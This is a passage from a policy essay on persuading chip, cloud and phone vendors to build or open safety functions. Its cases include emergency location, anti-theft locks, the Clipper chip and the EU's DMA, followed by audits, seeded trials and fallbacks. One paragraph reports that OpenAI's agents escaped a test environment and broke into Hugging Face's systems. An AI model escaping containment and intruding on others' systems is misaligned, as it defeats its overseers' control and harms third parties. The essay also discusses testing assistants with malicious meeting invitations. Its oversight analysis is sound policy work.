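Vendors cooperated fastest when they could design the feature themselves. Apple and Google took about six weeks to build an interface that matched their own views on privacy, while a national government couldn't get Apple to relax one Bluetooth restriction. A regulator that asks a chip designer for a specific mechanism may be refused too. It would often do better to state what it needs to know, such as whether a chip is outside China, and let the designer propose a mechanism.

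Only Microsoft's 2009 undertaking gave competitors a promise they could enforce. It came from years of pressure by a regulator that could impose large fines, so it was only partly voluntary. Developers that want comparable rights from a cloud company probably need support from a competition authority or from customers the company needs to keep. Pressure from large customers got them Enterprise Frontier Safeguards from Anthropic.

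### What would work for AI chips and clouds

The equal-footing rule would suit cloud hosting well, because the biggest providers compete with the developers they host. A hosting contract could require the cloud company to give an outside developer the same misuse alerts, search tools and response times as its own model team. The Windows case shows that a vendor can comply with such a rule by giving its own team poor access too, so the contract should also set a minimum level of access.

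A cloud company and a developer could share control of a split monitor, such as one suited to private inference, by dividing the keys as shim does. The cloud company would sign the small program that controls outgoing data, and the developer would sign updates to its detector. This would work only if the small program strictly limited what the detector could do, whereas shim lets a distributor run almost anything once its key is accepted.

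Microsoft's long overlap between certificates is also worth copying, but an expired certificate could cause more trouble in a data centre than it did on PCs. A key server that verifies an AI chip's attestation would normally check the date and reject an expired certificate, so a restarted machine might not get its keys. Vendors should issue replacement certificates months in advance and tell customers when they will stop accepting the old ones.

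A government could follow the central banks by writing a location check or a usage meter and giving it to chip designers for free. This would save the designers some work and let competitors use the same code. Users tolerated a hidden banknote detector in Photoshop, but a secret component in American chips would confirm foreign governments' fears of backdoors. The code and the list of participating companies would therefore have to be public.

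Partner programmes work when the vendor has something its partners need. Microsoft offered early access to its security platform, and Nvidia uses the same approach to spread its location software. But a programme reaches only companies that want to join. A smuggler can avoid it, much as a counterfeiter can choose software without the banknote detector.

The number of vendors matters too. Two companies controlled the operating systems on nearly all smartphones, so one agreement between them covered most of the population. A similar agreement is more realistic for chips than for cloud services, which have many more small providers.

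The measures also differ in how much they affect ordinary customers. Hardly anyone needs to scan banknotes, and contact tracing stayed optional for phone users. Monitoring a model or disabling a chip interferes with work that customers pay for, so goodwill is unlikely to be enough for the more intrusive measures.

Contact tracing also shows why an agreement should cover disputes about updates. When Apple and Google blocked the NHS update in 2021, the existing version kept working, so people continued to receive alerts. A developer should ask a cloud or operating system vendor to agree in writing that, if it rejects an update, the approved version can keep running while someone outside both companies reviews the decision, unless that version is causing harm. The vendor should also have to explain the rejection within a fixed number of days.

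## Winning cooperation through law and public purchasing

Governments can also order vendors to build a function, or buy products that contain it and hope other customers follow. They have tried both approaches with phones and encryption chips. Since 2025 the European Commission has been specifying which parts of their operating systems Apple and Google must open to competitors.

### Emergency calls that carry a location

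People who call an ambulance from a mobile phone don't always know where they are. According to AppleInsider's *iOS 11.3 to add support Advanced Mobile Location for first responders*, the phone network can usually locate them only to within a radius of about 2 km, whereas the phone's own GPS and wifi readings can narrow this to 50 metres or less. A 50-metre radius covers 1/1,600 of the area, so an ambulance crew may have to search a few buildings instead of a whole town.

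In 2014 British emergency services, mobile networks and phone makers developed Advanced Mobile Location (AML), which sends these readings automatically. When someone dials an emergency number, the phone turns on its location service, works out its position and sends it straight to the emergency services by text message or over the internet. The European Emergency Number Association, which promotes the technology, says the phone does this only during the call (EENA, 2020).

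EENA (2018) reports that Google added AML to Android in July 2016 and made it work on phones running versions as old as Android 4.0, from 2011. Google used Google Play Services, which it updates itself, so it didn't have to wait for each phone maker to issue a new version of Android. Apple added AML in iOS 11.3 in spring 2018.

A directive of December 2018 required EU member states to make location data from handsets available to emergency services, and a separate regulation required new smartphones sold in the EU from March 2022 to supply it. Google and Apple had already been supplying it for years by then, so the law mainly prevented them from dropping the function and put pressure on governments that couldn't yet receive the data. Those governments were holding up deployment, because Google and Apple activate Advanced Mobile Location (AML) one country at a time, once the national authorities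 are technically ready (EENA, 2020).

The gain in accuracy doesn't show how many lives AML has saved, since many callers can give an address. But the two companies gave up little by adding the function, because phones already had the necessary hardware and few customers would object to sharing their location with an ambulance crew.

### Anti-theft locks on phones

In 2013 San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, and New York State's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, pressed phone makers to let owners disable stolen phones remotely. The wireless industry's trade association warned that hackers could use such a "kill switch" to disable other people's phones. Gascón said US carriers had blocked Samsung's plan to sell phones with anti-theft software already installed.

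Apple released Activation Lock that September as part of iOS 7. A thief who erases a locked iPhone still can't set it up without the owner's password. Owners had to turn on the lock themselves until iOS 8 made it the default a year later, according to eWeek. Google and Microsoft then agreed to add similar locks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can 'kill switch' laws stop the rise in phone theft?* reports that the three companies' operating systems ran on 97% of smartphones sold in the United States.

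California's governor signed a law requiring the locks on 25 August 2014 (Kopytoff, 2014). The law applied to phones sold after 1 July 2015, except some older models that couldn't run the software. The lock had to survive a hard reset, and the phone had to prompt its buyer during set-up to enable it, according to The Register's *Super Cali signs a kill-switch, campaigners say it's atrocious* (2014). Retailers who knowingly sold phones that broke the rule faced penalties of $500 to $2,500. All the major makers decided to follow California's rule nationwide, FindLaw reports.

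Phone thefts fell before the law took effect. Consumer Reports estimated that thieves stole 3.1 million phones in the United States in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, a drop of about a third. The law can't have caused this directly, although the threat of it may have persuaded phone makers to act sooner. The 2013 figure was also unusually high. According to eWeek, it was 94% above the previous year's, which implies about 1.6 million thefts in 2012. Thefts in 2014 were still well above that level.

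San Francisco provides better evidence that the locks worked. A law enforcement report from June 2014 found that iPhone thefts there had fallen by 38% since Apple introduced its lock. Robberies of Samsung phones, which did not yet have one, had risen by 12%. A general fall in street crime would have affected both brands. But some thieves may have switched to Samsung phones, in which case the 38% overstates the benefit to the city. For example, if thieves had previously taken 1,000 phones of each brand, the total would have fallen by 13%, from 2,000 to 1,740.

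Supporters also pointed to a 25% fall in thefts in New York and a halving in London, according to TweakTown's *Smartphone kill switch legislation has led to drop in phone theft*. These totals add little because they aren't compared with figures for unlocked phones. Tom's Guide's *California Kill-Switch Law Based on Garbage Research* strongly criticized the studies used to promote the bill, though it said the law was good in theory.

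The digital-rights group EFF opposed a kill-switch mandate. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers call for a smartphone 'kill switch'* quotes EFF's Adi Kamdar, who wrote that "technology is fast; the law is slow." Critics also feared that police could switch off phones during a protest. California partly addressed this by applying its existing limits on government shutdowns of phone service to any request to use the locks. In ordinary use, the phone's owner decides when to lock it.

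### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced what it called a voluntary programme to make phone calls more secure while meeting the needs of law enforcement, according to a report from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 1994). The programme relied on an encryption chip called Clipper, for which the government would keep spare keys, an arrangement known as key escrow.

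Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains how the chip gave the government access to encrypted calls. Each call used a temporary session key, and at the start of the call the chip sent a copy of that key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Two government agencies each held half of the chip's key, so an official tapping the line needed both halves to decrypt the copy and then the call. The government classified the encryption method and put it in a tamper-resistant chip, so outside experts couldn't freely examine it.

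The government tried to create a market for Clipper through its own purchases. It made the system a federal standard in February 1994 and ordered about 9,000 AT&T phone encryption devices. Officials hoped that large orders would lower the price and that companies dealing with the government would buy compatible equipment. The government also promised easier export for products with the chip while restricting exports of other strong encryption.

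Few private customers bought devices with escrowed keys. They could get strong encryption without escrow, including free software such as PGP, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a device that American officials could tap.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use Clipper's encryption while blocking the government's access. His paper, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, describes how he exploited the Law Enforcement Access Field, the block of data that contained the encrypted session key. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless this block passed a check. The check was only 16 bits long, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average with the prototype hardware. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but officials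 would find no usable session key in the block.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology replied that the chip still met its basic design objective of giving users very secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps (NIST (1994)). Blaze's method let determined users avoid the wiretaps without weakening their security. A longer check would have made his method impractical, so the flaw alone probably didn't end the project. Clipper had too few willing buyers, and it lasted only until 1996, according to *Remember the Clipper chip?*.

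### Which objections to Clipper apply to AI chips

Nvidia has used Clipper as an argument against built-in controls on AI chips. Some objections to Clipper depended on its secret design, but AI chip controls don't need a secret design. A chip designer can publish the code for a location check or a licence and invite outsiders to attack it.

The danger of escrowed keys also depends on what the keys can do. Clipper's keys could open private conversations. The key an AI chip uses to sign its location replies or meter readings proves only which chip signed them, so a thief could use it to impersonate the chip but not to read its owner's data. The key that signs firmware is more dangerous, but chip designers hold such keys whether or not a government requires new controls.

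A compulsory licence would bring back much of the original problem, because whoever controlled the licensing key could stop the owner's work, even without being able to read it.

Foreign buyers would have the same commercial objection as in 1993, whatever the technical design. They have fewer alternatives now, because they can't download a substitute for an Nvidia chip. This lack of alternatives would help the US government impose controls for a while, but would also give other countries a stronger reason to develop their own chips.

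Blaze's discovery is a warning about any control that the device's owner wants to defeat. The owner has the hardware and plenty of time, and one successful method can be used on every copy of the device. A designer can fix faulty firmware with an update but can't rewire chips already sold. Controls built into circuits therefore need public testing on prototypes before mass production.

### What Apple must open under EU law

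The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms many businesses need to reach their customers. Article 6(7) requires the maker of a covered operating system to give other companies access, free of charge, to the same hardware and software features that its own products use. According to the European Commission, the maker can limit access only where strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the system's integrity. Microsoft made a similar promise about Windows security software in 2009, but the DMA is legislation and covers many more features.

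On 19 March 2025 the Commission adopted two decisions specifying how Apple must comply. One covered nine iPhone features, including notifications, pairing and fast file transfers, that are used mainly with devices such as watches and headphones. Apple must make these features work as well with other companies' devices as with its own, under deadlines that run from 2025 to June 2027.

The second decision set up a process for developers who want access to other features. According to the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*, a request goes through these steps:

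1. Apple decides within 20 working days whether the request is eligible.
2. It gives the developer a project plan within 40 working days.
3. It builds the solution in 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on the complexity.
4. It releases the solution in a suitable update, no more than 24 months after the process began.

If Apple rejects a request, it must give reasons. The developer can appeal to an internal board and then ask for an independent conciliator, whose recommendation is binding only if both sides accept it. Apple pays for conciliation for small and medium-sized companies. It must not share confidential information from requests with the teams that make its competing products. It must also give notice before ending a solution and support it for at least three more major releases.

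These rights are much stronger than those most safety developers have today, but two years is a long wait for a tool against a new type of fraud. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2025) criticized the deadlines as too long and the documentation duties as too weak.

### Apple's objections and the missing features

Apple argued in *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025) that the law forced it to expose private data. Other companies had asked for the full content of users' notifications and the history of wifi networks users had joined, which could reveal a visit to a fertility clinic. Apple said the European Commission had not accepted privacy or security as a valid reason to refuse. By September 2025, Apple had delayed several features in the EU, including live translation through AirPods, control of an iPhone from a Mac, and two map functions that store places and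 routes.

Apple's objection to the legal test was reasonable. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) quotes the Commission's reasoning that legislators considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for limiting access but chose only system integrity. Apple's notifications example is less convincing, since a watch must receive a message to display it, and Apple's own watch already does so. A rule limiting what watch makers can do with messages would protect users better than reserving the function for Apple.

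The dispute grew in June 2026, when Apple announced a new assistant, Siri AI, and said iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the Commission's interpretation of the law would have required Apple to let any assistant read private data and control other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple had offered to build an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, to give other assistants the same abilities more safely. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months.

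The Commission refused. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's alone" and that the Commission had only rejected an 18-month exemption, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. Apple's security concern is real, but 18 months of exclusive access could also have given Siri AI a lasting lead. The Commission could have offered a shorter delay that ended once the intermediary passed independent tests.

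Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September without Siri AI in the EU, according to Punto Informatico's *Braccio di ferro tra Apple e UE*. *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* reports that Apple still gave no EU launch date when it issued test versions of iOS 27.3. EU users can run Siri AI on a Mac, whose operating system is not subject to these duties.

Apple has also fought the law in court. Reuters' *Apple loses challenge against EU's rules over App Store, iPhone rules* reports that the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's designation of iOS and the App Store on 8 July 2026. Engadget's *Apple loses legal fight over its App Store 'gatekeeper' status in Europe* reports that Apple's separate challenge to a 2025 decision on opening iOS was still pending then.

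Breaking the DMA can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* confirms that gatekeepers can decide not to launch a product in the EU. A vendor can therefore comply with an equal-access rule by withholding a feature from everyone there, including its own customers.

A right of access can also be hard to use. Apple now allows browsers in the EU to use their own engines, the software that displays web pages. Mozilla says Apple's conditions would force it to publish a separate version of Firefox, to which users would have to move their bookmarks and passwords by hand. Shivam's *Why Mozilla wants EU to challenge Apple's iPhone browser restrictions* reports that in November 2026 Mozilla and other organisations asked the Commission to act.

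### Could these duties help safety tools?

The Commission went further with Google, requiring it in a decision of 16 July 2026 to open 11 Android features to competing AI services, most of them by 1 August 2027. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, these features include live data from the microphone, camera and screen, actions inside other apps, and the simulated taps that only Google's own services, such as Gemini, can currently use. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Google has appealed.

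A company that makes a scam detector or a monitor for AI agents could benefit from this decision, since live access to the screen and microphone would give these tools much of the information they need. It is less clear whether a cloned-voice detector could get both sides of a phone call. The Commission mentions showing a user's flight details during a call as one possible use, but doesn't list call audio as a separate feature. Google's Scam Detection analyses calls, so a developer could argue for equal access, though the argument would be weaker if Google didn't offer that service in the EU.

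Blocking a dangerous action is harder, because none of the 11 features clearly allows one company's tool to stop another company's agent from making a payment. Article 6(7) gives developers access to what the vendor's own services use, so a separate law would be needed to make Google build a safety function it lacks.

The same access would also help harmful apps. Google can require certification for five of the features, including simulated taps and central access to data from other apps. Users can still choose an uncertified assistant for these five, and Google warns that scammers could exploit this option. Any app can use the other six features, including live microphone, camera and screen data, without certification if the user consents.

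The certification terms could become a safety measure. Bologa suggests testing each assistant with a malicious meeting invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service, and a calendar permission the user has withdrawn. Google's own assistant would face the same tests, and major updates could trigger new ones. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May, so regulators and safety researchers have a few months to propose such tests.

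Wolters Kluwer objects that Google will write the criteria, approve outside certifiers and be able to suspend competitors temporarily. It contrasts this with the Apple decision, in which the Commission said a gatekeeper shouldn't choose who benefits from access. Google's role creates a serious conflict of interest, but somebody must be able to stop a malicious assistant quickly. Google could keep the power to suspend an assistant in an emergency while an independent body set the tests and heard appeals.

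The DMA would be less useful for other layers. Article 6(7) applies to operating systems and virtual assistants, so it doesn't give a developer the right to use a chip's signing key or read the logs on Amazon Bedrock. The Commission has opened investigations into whether AWS and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers and whether the DMA suits cloud services. Designating them as gatekeepers would not by itself extend Article 6(7) to their logs.

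### Why some requirements worked better than others

**Four attempts to get vendors to build or open a function**

| | Emergency location | Anti-theft locks | Clipper | DMA access duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Send a position during an emergency call | Disable a stolen phone | Encrypt calls but let officials decrypt them | Open any covered feature that the vendor's own products use |
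| Benefit to the device's owner | Faster help | Less reason to steal the phone | Strong encryption, also available without escrow | More choice, but some features arrive late |
| Existing technology | GPS, wifi and text messages | Phone-finding services | Little; it needed a new chip | Existing features, often built only for internal use |
| Open standard | Yes | No common standard | No; the method was classified | Vendors must document the access they provide |
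| Standing outside access | None; sharing ends with the call | None in ordinary use; the owner controls the lock | Government agencies held the keys | Other companies, with the user's consent |
| Result by late 2026 | Built into iPhones and Android phones | Became standard; thefts fell, partly for other reasons | Abandoned by 1996 | Still in dispute |

Four cases are too few to establish which of these conditions matters most, but an open standard seems necessary only when different organisations have to exchange data. An emergency centre has to be able to read messages from every brand of phone, whereas an anti-theft lock only has to work with the phone maker's servers. The benefit to the owner seems more important. Apple and Google had a commercial reason to help customers in an emergency or after a theft, and the law then made it harder for any maker to leave the function out.

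A location check for AI chips meets several of these conditions. It has one narrow function, can use signing keys that the chips already have, and doesn't need access to the customer's data. It benefits an honest owner less, unless it also helps recover stolen servers or speeds up export approval. Repeated checks give an outsider a form of standing access, so a rule should limit how often they happen and who receives the results. A remote off-switch would be much harder to introduce, because it would give outsiders lasting power over the chip and most owners would gain nothing from it.

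Governments could also use their purchasing power better than they did with Clipper. Buying Clipper devices for officials did little for law enforcement unless the people police wanted to wiretap bought them too. But a health ministry that runs an AI model on patients' records could require confidential computing and attestation in its cloud contract and benefit even if no other customer wanted them. Cloud companies already have most of the necessary hardware, so a few large public contracts might persuade them to build the missing service, which they could then sell to everyone else.

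## Testing an arrangement and preparing for its failure

A health ministry that requires attestation in its cloud contract must still check whether the cloud company provides it and decide what to do if it doesn't. Banks have the same problem because they run essential systems on the same clouds as AI developers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 law on financial companies' technology suppliers, therefore sets out much of what contracts with these suppliers must contain. AI developers and regulators could borrow most of these requirements.

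### What to put in writing

DORA requires a bank and its supplier to set out their rights and duties in one written document, according to Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022). AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, lists terms such as where the supplier processes data, how it helps during incidents, and how much notice either side must give to end the contract. If the service supports a critical function, the supplier must also report to the bank, test its contingency plans and accept audits by the bank or a third party. Hannes Snellman explains that other contracts can't limit these audit rights, but that the two sides can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights.

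A vendor can interpret a vague audit clause narrowly. A speaker quoted by ABA Banking Journal (2023) advised banks to set out their audit expectations in the contract or risk poor responses later.

**An agreement checklist, with invented terms for a cloud company that monitors misuse of a developer's model**

| Question | Too vague | Possible to check |
|---|---|---|
| What must the vendor do? | "Monitor for misuse" | Compare each account's requests over 30 days and alert the developer within four hours of a match |
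| What evidence must it give? | "Regular reports" | Weekly counts of requests scanned, alerts raised and alerts closed, for each model and region |
| Who may check? | "Audits by mutual agreement" | An auditor chosen by the developer, twice a year and after any serious incident, with access to the raw logs |
| How much notice does it owe before a change? | "Reasonable notice" | 90 days for terms and interfaces; the same day for urgent security fixes, with reasons |
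| What happens if it refuses? | "The parties will discuss" | The developer treats the traffic as unmonitored and can leave, while the vendor keeps the service running for 180 days |

A regulator that has no contract with the vendor can fill in the same table from the vendor's public statements and ask about the gaps. If the vendor won't answer, the regulator should assume the function is missing. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend, based on financial auditing, that an AI auditor draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason.

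### How much an arrangement covers

Suppose that owners have enrolled 40% of a country's AI chips in a location-checking programme. Of the enrolled chips, 70% can attest, and 90% of those report on time. With these invented numbers, the programme covers about a quarter of the country's chips:

0.40 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.252

If the country has 10,000 chips, 4,000 are enrolled, 2,800 of those can attest, and 2,520 of those report on time.

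These percentages can be multiplied because each is a share of the chips that passed the previous step. If a vendor instead quoted all three as shares of the country's 10,000 chips, the share that met all three conditions could be anywhere from zero to 40%, and the vendor would have to count those chips directly. A buyer should therefore ask what total each percentage is based on, and ask for a total if the vendor gives only a count, as Nvidia does for Fleet Intelligence.

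By the same calculation, doubling enrolment would increase coverage the most, to about 50%. Coverage would rise only to 28% if every chip that could attest reported on time.

The programme will detect less than 25% of smuggled chips, because smugglers can choose chips that nobody has enrolled. It covers 63% of enrolled chips (0.70 × 0.90), so if only ten of every 100 smuggled chips were enrolled, it would cover about six of the 100. If smugglers avoided enrolled chips altogether, it would cover none, and the vendor could still truthfully advertise 25% coverage. A few stolen chips could also go unnoticed among the 280 that, in this example, miss the reporting deadline for ordinary reasons.

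### Signs that an arrangement is failing

**Six ways an arrangement can fail**

| Failure | Early sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes its terms | Two dated copies of a policy page differ | Save copies automatically and ask which version the contract follows |
| The vendor withdraws an interface | The documentation calls it "legacy", or the vendor starts rejecting updates | Get an end date in writing and start moving to the replacement |
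| The rollout is only partial | The vendor gives the number of users or chips but no total | Calculate coverage for each region, model and chip generation |
| The vendor checks itself | Every report is a pass, and the vendor picks the sample | Run seeded trials and bring in an outside auditor |
| The vendor is also a competitor or investor | Its own products get alerts, features or fixes sooner | Compare response times and require separate teams |
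| Another government can give the vendor orders | It stops answering certain questions or says that the law prevents it | Get legal advice on possible orders and arrange a supplier elsewhere |

A conflict of interest doesn't prove bad faith, but outsiders can't easily tell which of a vendor's roles influenced a decision, as with Amazon's report of the flaw in Fable 5.

Inspectors, like customers, have less power over a supplier controlled from abroad. According to DORA's text on EUR-Lex, European supervisors can inspect a critical supplier's premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the host country doesn't object. Otherwise they have to rely on the documents they can get and record how being unable to inspect affected their work. DORA also bars financial companies from using a critical supplier based outside the EU unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of being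 designated critical. This gives supervisors a local company to question, though the engineers and machines may be in another country.

### Tests that don't rely on the vendor's word

In a seeded trial, the customer plants a case that it knows the vendor should report and waits to see whether the vendor does. A developer could use a test account to imitate an attacker with stolen passwords, aiming the requests at its own dummy systems. A chip regulator could ask a company to move a few enrolled servers between two approved sites without updating the register. The vendor should agree to such trials in the contract, so that it doesn't close the account or call the police, but it shouldn't know when they will happen.

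A handful of trials proves little. A vendor that misses one case in ten has a 35% chance of catching all ten planted cases (0.9¹⁰) and a 4% chance of catching all 30. Even 30 successes don't show whether the vendor would catch types of attack the tester didn't think of, and they are worthless if the vendor can recognise test accounts. Brundage and colleagues suggest a related technique for test questions, in which the auditor adds distinctive "canary" text that can later reveal whether a company trained its model on the questions.

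Comparing two companies' records requires less cooperation. A chip designer's shipments to a data centre should roughly match the centre's own inventory, and the computing hours on a cloud company's bill should match the developer's account of its training runs. A mismatch shows an investigator where to look, but not which record is wrong. The records have to come from separate sources. If two cloud companies both copy their results from Nvidia's checking service, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

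Public code and logs let many outsiders look for problems at little cost to the customer. Published code is useful only if the vendor runs it, so Apple's phones check servers against a public log before sending them requests. Someone also has to read the log, and a customer that depends on it should pay for regular reviews instead of assuming that volunteers will do them.

### How far auditors can reach a developer's suppliers

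The most detailed plan for auditing AI developers, proposed by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, would require auditors to understand a developer's computing hardware, its models and systems, and its governance. Auditors would learn how much hardware the developer has and what it is for. Computing time that the developer can't account for might indicate poor records or a secret training run.

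The proposal covers suppliers only at its most demanding levels. At the third of its four levels, auditors would have access to everything in the developer's company but still couldn't detect a compromised hardware supply chain. The fourth level adds hardware attestation, surprise inspections, and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. In January the paper estimated that the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

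**Rough cost of an audit at each level, according to Brundage and colleagues**

| Level | Cost | Limits on what it shows about suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Relies heavily on the developer's statements |
| 2 | $1 million or more | Includes records of computing use, but could miss undisclosed training runs |
| 3 | Several million dollars a year | Can't detect compromised hardware supply chains |
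| 4 | Several million dollars a year | Few gaps, but not yet feasible |

The proposal covers companies that develop the most capable models, but not those that only deploy them. An audit of Anthropic could therefore examine how Anthropic uses AWS's machines, but it wouldn't by itself give the auditor a right to question AWS's staff or read the Bedrock logs. Anthropic would have to secure that right in its hosting contract with AWS.

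Banks show that such access is possible. An older American Banker article, *Timely reminder about who bears responsibility for cloud security*, reported the view that a bank's security chief could hardly ever audit a cloud company's facilities. European banks now audit AWS together every year through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a non-profit association. According to AWS News' *AWS successfully completes CCAG 2024 pooled audit with European financial institutions* (2025), the 2024 audit covered access controls and incident response and included fieldwork at two locations, in Europe and North America. The description of the audit as a success is AWS's own.

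AI developers could form a similar group to share the cost and spare the cloud company a separate visit from each customer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that many AI assessors are small and can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The group's auditors would avoid this problem because they would work for the customers.

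An audit of the customer's own systems can also reveal a supplier's mistakes, though it can't fix them. The inspector general of the US agency that insures bank deposits audited the agency's cloud systems and found that cloud providers were solely responsible for certain vulnerabilities. It said the providers should correct them (FDIC OIG, 2025). An AI developer's contract should set a deadline for such repairs.

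European financial supervisors can also act without a bank's help. DORA lets them inspect critical suppliers, demand documents from them and ask what they have done about earlier recommendations. A supplier that doesn't comply can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for at most six months, or about 0.5% of a year's turnover in total. These fines don't apply to a supplier that ignores the recommendations themselves. The supervisors are looking for risks to financial companies, so they would check whether AWS could survive an outage but have little reason to check whether its misuse detector works.

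The United States has no comparable power over AI suppliers, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The underlying accord of September 2026 also lacks some major vendors. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. Nvidia did sign, but the accord concerns the safety of AI models, so its auditor may never examine the firmware or location software that other companies' safety measures need.

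### What an auditor needs to see

A 2026 investigation of OpenAI shows how much a company can limit an audit it has agreed to. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

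Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. A contract can reduce this pressure by giving auditors the right to publish their conclusions and to state what the company removed.

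Auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small programs to act as auditors, varying the programs' size, the number of queries they could send and how much of a model's inner workings they could access. More queries and larger programs helped most in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the model's inner workings mattered most for detecting whether a developer had passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another.

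Both experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so they don't show how much access an auditor of Claude or GPT would need. Still, when a vendor checks itself, a large sample of results might be enough for someone who suspects honest mistakes, but anyone who suspects false reports should insist on the raw records.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anyone whose safety plan includes such a test also needs a plan for models released without it.

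### Fallbacks and their costs

**Four fallbacks for a developer whose cloud company stops monitoring misuse**

| Fallback | Preparation | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | A tested copy of the service on another cloud | Idle machines, another security review and one more place to steal the weights from | Fails if both clouds have the same problem |
| Safeguards inside the model | A version trained to refuse more requests, with stricter filters | Training and testing; more refusals of legitimate work | Can't compare requests over time |
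| Reduced service | Lower usage limits, fewer tools for agents, or access only for vetted customers | Lost sales and delays for honest users | A patient attacker can continue slowly |
| Withdrawal | A takedown procedure tested with every host | All income from the model; customers lose a service they may depend on | Doesn't affect stolen or published copies |

A second supplier is the only one of these options that could keep the full service running with its monitoring intact. Whether it is worth the money depends on how often the first supplier fails. If spare capacity costs $3 million a year and each day without service costs $1 million (both invented figures), the spare capacity saves money if it prevents more than three lost days a year. This calculation leaves out harm to the public, which may justify a second supplier even when lost sales don't.

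Two suppliers may also share a hidden weakness, such as the same chip firmware or checking service. A banking group has recommended that cloud companies publish a list of all the services each of their main services depends on and give customers evidence of resilience tests (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). AI developers need the same list to judge whether their backup is separate.

Moving to a new supplier takes time, so the old one has to keep working in the meantime. According to Travers Smith, DORA contracts must include an exit strategy, such as a mandatory transition period. For an AI developer, this period should cover the monitoring and the stored logs as well as the model. Otherwise the service would keep running for months without the safety measure.

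The developer should decide in advance what triggers each step. For example, it could turn off agents' riskier tools when misuse alerts have been down for four hours, limit the model to vetted customers after a day, and withdraw it after three days. A named person should be authorized to take these steps, including at night and on weekends, because a team that has to debate lost revenue during an incident will probably wait too long.

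Safety tools can cause an emergency, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024. Vendors should therefore try updates on a few machines first, and customers should decide what their systems will do if a safety check stops working. A public chatbot can usually stop until its monitor is working again, but a hospital's diagnostic system may need to keep running for a few hours under closer human supervision, even if the attestation server has failed and nobody can confirm which model is running.

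The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident plans adapted to AI supply chains third for cost-effectiveness among security priorities. Developers need to rehearse such a plan with their vendors. Once or twice a year, a developer could move a small share of its traffic to its second cloud and ask each host to take down a test model. This would show how long each host takes and, if the test is on a Sunday, whether anyone answers the emergency number.
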